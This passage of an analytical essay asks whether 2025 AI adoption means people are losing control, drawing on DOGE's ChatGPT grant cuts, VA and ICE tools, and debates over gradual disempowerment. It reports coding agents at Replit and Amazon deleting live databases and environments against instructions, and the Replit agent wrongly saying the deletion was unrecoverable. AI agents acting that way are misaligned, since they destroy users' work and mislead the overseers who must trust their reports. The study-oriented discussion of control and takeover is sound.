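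DOGE didn't let the endowment rescue any of the 760 grants that ChatGPT had marked as DEI. It then also cancelled most of the 400 unmarked grants, because it presumed that anything from the Biden years was wasteful unless it suited the new administration. About 40 grants survived. If all of them were unmarked, as DOGE's rules required, DOGE cancelled every marked grant and about 90% of the unmarked ones. If ChatGPT had marked none of the 760, and DOGE had spared the same 10% of them, only about 76 more grants would have survived.

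ChatGPT classified each grant, but people had made the larger decision to cancel nearly everything. The letters to grant holders cited the president's agenda and an executive order on shrinking the bureaucracy, not ChatGPT's reasons. ChatGPT's classifications still affected people's livelihoods, since each of those 76 or so grants paid for somebody's work.

McMahon suspended the terminations later in 2025, before her final ruling in May 2026, but some losses were hard to reverse by then. One scholar lost a fellowship that depended on $30,000 from the endowment, and others had taken leave from teaching because their grants required it. The government couldn't shift the blame to the software either. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* quotes McMahon calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument".

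This case would not have stood out in any of the 2025 adoption figures. ChatGPT's answers came to less than 140,000 characters, a trivial amount of AI output. If Fox's account had been in the sample for OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, his questions would probably have been classified as "asking", because he sought information to inform a decision. Even the court learned of ChatGPT's role only after it rejected the 27 documents that the government first produced as the full record. The government then handed over about 3,700 more.

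### Contracts and recruits

A few weeks before the grant terminations, DOGE used AI to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs about 170 hospitals for veterans. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, finished the first version of the program on his second day on the job. The program, which ProPublica obtained from a source, used a language model to read about the first 2,500 words of each contract and label it "munchable" if it seemed inessential.

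The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia had told it to spare direct patient care, but had not told it how the department worked or which contracts the law required. ProPublica reviewed the instructions and found that even internet service was on the list. The model also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

The effect of these labels on what the VA cancelled is much less clear. Lavingia said people reviewed every contract before the VA cancelled it, and he would never advise anyone to "run my code and do what it says". The VA described several rounds of review by contracting experts and senior staff. But many employees told ProPublica they couldn't tell who made the final decisions. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that the VA's secrecy left people no reason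 to be confident that anyone had done the necessary checks.

By June 2025 the VA had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica had found at least two dozen of them on the flagged list, so between about 1% and 30% of the flagged contracts had been cancelled. Most had survived so far, whereas no grant that ChatGPT marked as DEI could be rescued. This suggests that VA staff kept considerable authority over the model's suggestions, although some contracts may have survived only because nobody had got to them yet. One of the cancelled contracts was for maintaining a gene sequencing device for cancer research. Nobody outside the VA knows whether it was cancelled because of the model's label or an employee's judgement.

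In the autumn, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used an AI tool to pick out recruits who had already worked as police officers. These recruits needed four weeks of online training, while others had to take an eight-week in-person course that covered immigration law and firearms. The tool also put people with no police background on the shorter track, according to The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, which relays an NBC News report based on two anonymous sources. Many went straight to field offices. According to The Daily Beast, the tool classified most new applicants as police officers.

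Of the government cases, this one looks most like plain delegation. The tool sorted recruits, and the agency acted on the result. Apparently nobody checked it against the résumés first, which would have exposed the mistake in minutes. The officials told NBC that field offices give new officers further instruction and that the affected recruits had probably received it. Managers' choices may have mattered more than the tool. In December 2026, CBS News' *ICE weakened training requirements for new recruits as it ramped up hiring* reported a federal watchdog's finding that ICE had slashed training for thousands of new officers, so even recruits whom the tool sorted correctly might have received too little.

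The Census Bureau's AI survey covers only firms, and Perplexity's study of its browser agent excluded government accounts, so neither would have included these three cases.

### Agents with access to live systems

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent nine days building an app with a coding agent from Replit, whose platform also hosted the app's database. He then told the agent to freeze the code. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent deleted the live database during this freeze.

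Lemkin hadn't delegated this choice. He had given the agent access to the database and then told it to make no changes, but the instruction didn't restrict that access. An agent can therefore make a decision that nobody authorized it to make, and a definition of delegation based on authority doesn't quite cover such cases.

The damage turned out to be small. The database held business contacts, and Replit recovered it, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The Stack points out that Replit's guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin was relying on the agent both to do the work and to assess the damage, and he seems to have believed it when it said it couldn't undo the deletion.

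This barely qualifies as a consequential decision because recovery was easy. It also shows why estimates such as Anthropic's, that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, are difficult to make from a single tool call. The same deletion command can have very different consequences depending on whether the database has a backup.

Amazon's case involved a larger system, and its cause is disputed. In mid-December, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system went down for 13 hours. The outage mainly affected China, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

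Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a faulty set of access permissions) and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It received no customer inquiries about the interruption and calls the newspaper's claim of a second outage false. The two explanations of the December event are compatible, because faulty permissions can explain why the deletion went through but not why the agent chose it. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that one engineer could previously have given an agent such access without a colleague's approval.

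Either deletion would appear in a usage index as a few tool calls among thousands. A count of AI-written code would probably miss both, because deleting a database or an environment adds no code.

### Decisions that people made, or may have made

People made the decision to cut jobs at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, so it does not count as a decision made by AI. In July 2025 the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service staff after introducing a voice bot to sort incoming calls. It reversed the cuts in August and admitted to Information Age that its decision had been wrong. Staff could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave voluntarily (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*).

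The bot decided how to handle calls, and managers decided to cut jobs based on what they expected the bot to achieve. The bank claimed the bot was reducing call volumes. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* says that volumes were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. An adoption survey would have counted the bank as an AI user before and after it reversed the cuts, without recording the mistake or who made it.

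*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over hiring software, could involve far more people than any of the five cases, but it fails the test because nobody has yet established what the AI decided. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards, all without success. He and four other applicants over 40 allege that Workday's AI discriminates by age. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) provisionally allowed them to sue on behalf of others in the same position.

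One of the tools compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday denies that it recommends applicants or screens them out, and says employers can ignore its AI features or turn them off. An employer could therefore treat the rating as a hint or never open applications marked "low".

The court's definition of who can join the case covers applicants whom the AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them, as long as the employer received the result or the software rejected them automatically. It excludes applicants whom the software sorted only by criteria the employer had selected, because Workday would then be no different from a spreadsheet. Including people who were only scored makes sense in a discrimination case, because a biased score can hurt an applicant's chances even if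 a person makes the final choice. But it means a victory for Mobley wouldn't necessarily establish that employers had delegated hiring decisions.

Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications on its platform since September 2020. Recruiters and simple filters may have made most of those rejections, so the figure doesn't measure decisions by AI. A further court ruling in June 2026 didn't settle the merits of the case, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

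### Approval that changes nothing

The humanities case is also an unusually clear example of nominal approval. Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, was legally responsible for its grants, and the termination letters carried his name. But Fox typed the signature and sent the letters from an account outside the agency. McDonald let DOGE use his name, but he didn't approve each termination or know that ChatGPT had supplied the reasons.

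McDonald looked at the list and, on 1 April, asked Fox to spare any project whose stated reason showed no link to DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McDonald therefore had only formal authority. Fox and Cavanaugh had most of the real authority, but they gave some of it to ChatGPT by copying its explanations word for word into the final list. When lawyers later showed McDonald several of those explanations, he said they made no sense or didn't justify cancelling the grant.

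A high approval rate alone wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the endowment's chairs had accepted more than 90% of its advisory council's recommendations in earlier years. Outside experts, staff and the council had all examined those applications, so a chair could reasonably rely on their work. Fox and Cavanaugh never read the applications. A signature on their list was backed by almost no review, but it looked the same as a signature on a recommendation that dozens of people had considered.

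People can miss serious errors even when they have the power to refuse, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did with the planted dangerous command. The effect on a large batch of decisions is easy to calculate. If AI makes *N* recommendations, a fraction *e* are wrong and reviewers catch a fraction *d* of the wrong ones, the number of errors that take effect is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose a department receives 2,000 recommendations to cancel contracts, and a quarter of them are wrong. Reviewers who caught 90% of the errors would let 50 through, while reviewers who caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, would let through about 432. Contract specialists might do much better than people approving computer commands in a practice environment, but only if they have enough time and information. Before Lavingia arrived, some VA employees had a few hours to defend a contract, and one email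 limited them to 255 characters.

### Personal decisions in conversations with Claude

People can also hand over decisions about their own lives to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Raymond Douglas, who worked on the study, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which focuses on institutions.

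It calls people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom show what someone really values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for each. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". It also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user's regret.

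| Potential problem | What counts as severe | Severe cases | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 0.01 to 0.076% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the AI | 0.01 to 0.076% | 0.018% |

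The last column also includes conversations with moderate potential. Severe dependence on Claude for moral judgements or personal decisions was therefore rare, with each occurring in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. One group of users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude gave them the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying, and they seem to have sent the messages with little or no change. Some people later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

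Rates this low are sensitive to small errors in classification. The 0.018% for distorted actions corresponds to about 270 conversations. If the classifier wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, about 150 of those 270 would be false alarms. The researchers report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. However, Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actual harm as a probable lower bound, because many people who regret following Claude's advice never return to say so.

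The study also doesn't directly measure how often people delegated important decisions. Its scale for actions depends heavily on how many decisions a user hands over, so someone who lets Claude settle a single question, such as whether to leave a marriage, might rate only as moderate despite the stakes. Nor does the study count a person as disempowered if they delegate a decision by following Claude's advice and end up acting in line with their own values.

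Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health care or society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The most common use of Claude was among the least worrying by this measure, and an index that weights every conversation equally mostly reflects such uses. The Anthropic Economic Index wouldn't reliably identify the romantic scripts either, because a long exchange of drafts and replies could count as either automation or augmentation.

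The problem may have grown during 2025. Among conversations on which users submitted feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether people's behaviour changed or different people began to send feedback. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on ratings to find harmful conversations would tend to overlook them.

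## Whether delegated tasks add up to lost human control

When AI cancelled the wrong grants or deleted a live database in 2025, people noticed, and they could still sue, restore the data or change the rules. Gradual disempowerment, the incremental loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues warn about, would happen only if people could no longer do such things. An argument from adoption figures to gradual disempowerment needs five steps.

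| Step | Evidence it needs | Why the step before isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| People hand tasks to AI | Logs of what AI does at work | |
| Choices inside the tasks go too | Counts of who made each decision | Some tasks, such as translation, leave little to choose |
| Some of those choices are consequential | Records of what errors cost, and whom | Most choices inside a task are minor or easy to reverse |
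| Review becomes nominal | Planted errors that reviewers miss | People can skip trivial choices and still study serious ones |
| People can't take the work back | Failed attempts to overrule the AI or work without it | A firm that has stopped checking can start again |

The share of code that AI writes and the share of use that is "automation" are evidence only for the first step. The last step has the least evidence. METR's developers who refused to work without AI had come to depend on it, but they could have managed without it. Sharma and colleagues graded such reliance in Claude conversations. At the lowest grade, AI is one tool among many. At the moderate grade, people have difficulty functioning without it, become distressed when it is unavailable and take many of their problems to it. This reliance is unhealthy, but even these people could probably stop.

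Delegation also becomes harder to reverse over time. Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts within about a month, while it still had people who knew the work. A bank that discovered the same mistake after three years would have to recruit and train a new team, and might decide against it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, counts the last step as reached only if people lose their practical influence over important goals and permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. Dependence and temporary delegation don't qualify, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the goals and the rules. No adoption figure from 2025 could show such a loss, since nobody can observe permanence in a single year, so any useful warning would have to come from the earlier steps.

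### Who drew the inference in 2025

Few of the people who worry about gradual disempowerment argued from the coding and business figures. Journalists and business writers came closer, but they mostly stopped at the claim that people were delegating whole tasks. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) reported that three quarters of companies working with Claude used it for "full task delegation". The article misread the 77% figure, which was a share of API records, not of companies. It treated the figure as evidence of a threat to jobs and didn't mention control. Fouse, on the blog of the public relations firm Pinkston, interpreted the rise in directive conversations as people "delegating complete tasks".

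The disempowerment researchers thought they didn't yet know what to measure. In May 2025 Kulveit's co-author Raymond Douglas published a list of research projects, one of which was to find indicators of disempowerment, work out how to approximate them, and account for important things that are hard to measure. Douglas most wanted to do this project personally but admitted to having made no effort on it.

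Another co-author, David Duvenaud, did endorse usage data, but as a form of monitoring. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded on 21 August 2025, he praised the Anthropic Economic Index and wanted more companies to publish such data. He was speaking weeks before the index reported the 77%. He also warned that "good empowerment looks a lot like bad disempowerment", and compared people to a turkey that takes each day's feeding as proof of the farmer's goodwill. Some of his co-authors were trying to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index, a set of concrete questions for forecasters. Duvenaud said it was hard even to define what it means for a group to want something and be unable to get it.

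Douglas also began to publish roundups of warning signs. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* appeared on 6 October 2025, three weeks after the 77% figure, but didn't mention it. The roundup cited OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use and a study that found falling employment among young people in jobs that AI could automate. Douglas welcomed OpenAI's data but advised readers to be "a little suspicious" of what AI companies report about their own products, because they have an incentive to fudge the categories. For example, OpenAI had put relationships and personal reflection in the same top-level category as games and role-play.

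Most of Douglas's warning signs were events in institutions. The October roundup led with Albania appointing an AI system, Diella, as a government minister, apparently hoping it would gradually take on public procurement. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup #2*, in November, included a senior US Army general who used ChatGPT to help make command decisions. In January 2026, *GD Roundup #4* reported that JPMorgan's asset management business, which manages over $4 trillion for clients, had dropped the outside firms that advised it on shareholder votes and would use its own AI tool. None of these three roundups gave figures for the share of code written by AI or the number of firms with agents. In the January one, Douglas complained that "nobody really knows what AI is being used for".

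These events are better evidence than adoption rates of whether the decisions were consequential, because the decision in each case is at least known, but they are no better evidence of who checked the decisions. JPMorgan had previously relied on outside advisers, so its tool may have replaced their judgement rather than its own staff's, and Douglas notes that the tool's practical effect is unclear.

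The January roundup's figure for AI-written peer reviews comes closer to measuring delegated judgement. Pangram Labs, which makes software to detect AI text, estimated that 21% of the reviews at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, were written entirely by AI. If each paper had three reviews and the AI-written ones were distributed at random, about 0.9% of papers (0.21³) would have had only AI reviews, and about 11% would have had at least two. The share of text written by AI is more informative here than in programming because a review is supposed to be somebody's judgement. Even so, a reviewer may have read the paper carefully and had AI write up the verdict, and the conference's organisers still chose which papers to accept.

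A few less prominent projects did connect adoption to disempowerment. *Tracking AI Influence*, an online dashboard, presents measures of AI's growing role in society as indicators of disempowerment, and *Metrics to Track Human Influence*, part of a list of research gaps, names the Anthropic Economic Index as a resource. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, objects that many such proposals don't distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. It points out that if everyone had AI write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily be disempowered in any important sense. It suggests interviewing users, and sending human overseers examples they should flag to see whether they do. A commenter replied that this test would miss failures caused by institutions, such as a reviewer who spots the problem but keeps quiet for fear of liability.

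### How small delegations could weaken control

The worry may still be right, even though these figures are of limited use in the debate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how decisions to delegate could each be reasonable but together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. Execution choices could add up this way even if people do most of the planning. For example, ten thousand online shops might have the same coding agent write their refund software, with no developer mentioning delivery charges. If the agent usually leaves those charges out of refunds, thousands of shops will keep their customers' delivery money, although nobody chose that policy. Having an expert present might not help, since professional analysts in one experiment followed an agent's arbitrary preference 86% of the time.

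The best reply is that people can correct such choices once they see the results. When customers complain, a shop can change the line of code. A shared default may even be easier to fix than ten thousand separate mistakes, because the agent's maker can change how the agent writes all later code. But in hiring software, a rejected applicant may never learn that a default existed, and so won't complain about it. And a maker that can change ten thousand shops' policies at once has gained influence that the shops' owners have lost, even if people run the maker.

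Competition could make firms check less. Duvenaud expects that once machines are better at important work, employing a person for it will look irresponsible, like letting a child perform surgery. Firms may cut back on review well before that. For a firm that cares only about money, reviewing a piece of AI work pays if

*c* < *e* × *d* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of the review, *e* the chance of a serious error, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches it and *L* the firm's loss if nobody does. To take invented figures, let a review cost £20, let reviewers catch 80% of errors and let each missed error cost £10,000. Review then pays as long as more than one piece of work in 400 contains a serious error. When a better model gets below that rate, the firm stops reviewing, although each remaining error does as much harm as before. If customers bear half the loss, the firm stops sooner, at one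 in 200.

When a firm bears the whole loss, stopping may be sensible. The danger is harm to other people, or rare, large errors that an average doesn't show.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that competition generally rewards carelessness. They expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had the strongest safety record of the companies they compare, did well. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They accept that many industries, including mining, steamboats and meatpacking, once raced to the bottom on safety, but argue that regulation ended those races by making firms pay for the harm they caused,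 which raises *L* in the formula.

Self-driving cars are a favourable example, though, because crashes are public and a regulator can take a licence away. Errors in office work can stay hidden much longer, as the builders of the insurance agent found, and neither firms nor regulators can take into account losses they never hear about.

Reviewers may also lose the skills that review requires. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the safety report cites a study in which clinicians' tumour detection rate was 6% lower after several months of performing colonoscopies with AI assistance. A similar decline among office reviewers would lower *d*, the share of errors they catch, and make each review less worth paying for. If reviewers caught 40% of errors instead of 80%, the firm in the example would stop reviewing once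 the error rate fell to one in 200, rather than one in 400, and its reviewers would get less practice.

However, one study of one medical procedure is weak evidence about programmers or lawyers. Employers can also have staff do some work unaided to stay in practice, as pilots practise flying by hand. But practice wouldn't fix the problem seen in Anthropic's paid testers, who became less likely to refuse a dangerous command over a single session, which is too short for anyone to forget much. Fewer, more important approval requests might help with that.

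### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades. They think counts of users overstate how much people use it. A widely reported study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. If those users made up 40% of the workforce and worked 40-hour weeks, they averaged between half an hour and three and a half hours a week using AI.

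Hours of use were a reasonable measure of dependence on chatbots in 2024, but they are a poor measure for agents, which keep working while the person does something else. A small amount of use can also have serious consequences, as it did for the humanities grants.

The essay's next argument is that organisations change slowly. Electric motors brought factories little benefit for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around production lines. The Census Bureau's figures fit this view so far, since the share of American firms using AI rose only slightly in the first half of 2026. But the heaviest users changed much faster than the average firm. Influence over an economy could shift through a few large companies while most small ones change little.

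Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest change where errors are most serious. They had compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimates of who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical formulas. The hospital software company Epic tried a more complex model to predict sepsis, but the model missed two thirds of cases. This is good evidence that modern AI spreads slowly in such fields, but it doesn't show that people kept control of the decisions. An official who always follows a simple formula's risk score gives up as much control as one who always follows a language model.

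The 2025 cases also show how AI can reach consequential decisions without going through slow processes such as regulatory review. A government official needed no approval to use a chatbot, whereas regulators examine a medical device before hospitals can use it. A few cases can't refute a forecast about decades, but rules written for products don't easily cover this kind of use.

On human approval, the essay is less reassuring than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a system in which a person must approve every AI decision usually loses much of the benefit of automation. Either the person becomes "a rubber stamp" or a less safe competitor wins. This is close to what the disempowerment researchers fear. The disagreement is over what happens next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to use other methods of control:

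- audits before and after deployment
- monitoring that calls in a person when something looks abnormal
- automatic cut-offs, such as the ones that halt trading in a market crash
- access limited to what a task needs
- actions designed to be reversible

They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, as factory workers came to supervise machines.

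The future the essay describes contains a great deal of delegation as defined here, since AI makes many choices that nobody checks beforehand. It doesn't reach the last step of the chain, loss of control, because people can still stop the machines and change their goals. Amazon tightened access to its live systems after a deletion by its agent, much as the essay predicts, but a hospital would suffer serious harm if it learned the same lesson from an outage.

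Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan repeated the figures on work hours under the heading that adoption "happens at human speed". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the two answer critics by emphasising that instant access to a tool isn't the same as integrating it into work. They also say they find it hard to compromise with the view in "AI 2027", a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, because the two sides disagree about what causes social change.

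Critics have mostly accepted the evidence on slow adoption but questioned what follows from it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that tests overstate AI's usefulness and that organisations slow its spread, but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor still understate its impact. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces the dispute to where progress happens. In "AI 2027", a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory, so slow adoption by other firms offers little protection. If AI is a normal technology, each advance depends on experience of real use. What happens inside the AI companies is therefore an important test, and by 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development.

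A sympathetic article in the British magazine Prospect supports the essay with the example of the Mayo Clinic. The hospital uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. This is evidence against job losses, and so against one route to disempowerment, but it doesn't show how often those radiologists disagree with the software.

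*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they combine people's slow loss of influence with an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has continued so far, but even the best agent still failed more than half of the Remote Labor Index's projects in November 2026. It was therefore not yet the superior substitute for people that Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on.

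### How far each finding should move opinion

Both sides can accept nearly every adoption figure from 2025, which suggests that the figures are weak evidence between them. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Take two explanations: *growing delegation*, in which people increasingly leave decisions to AI unchecked, and *better assistance*, in which AI improves at work that people still specify and check. Then

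new odds = old odds × (chance of the finding under growing delegation ÷ chance of it under better assistance)

The percentages below are illustrative, not estimates from data, and each row starts from even odds.

| Finding | Chance under growing delegation | Chance under better assistance | New probability of growing delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive use rises | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| AI makes most planning decisions | 50% | 5% | 91% |
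| People make most planning decisions | 50% | 95% | 34% |

A rise in directive use is only weak evidence that people are losing control, because better models would cause one anyway. The evidence is even weaker if part of the rise came from a change in the model that labelled the conversations, as it did in August 2025.

Evidence that AI made most of the planning decisions would be far more informative. Anthropic found that users made about 70% of them, which lowers the probability to 34% on these numbers. But someone who expects delegation to begin with execution and reach planning only later might put the chance of that finding at 80% if delegation is growing, in which case the probability would fall only to 46%.

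Once a reader has taken one adoption figure into account, the next should hardly change their estimate. The share of code written by AI, the number of firms with agents and the share of automated API traffic all tend to rise when models improve, so they are far from independent. Five independent findings, each as informative as the rise in directive use, would together raise a 50% probability to 81%, but five adoption figures like these would raise it much less.
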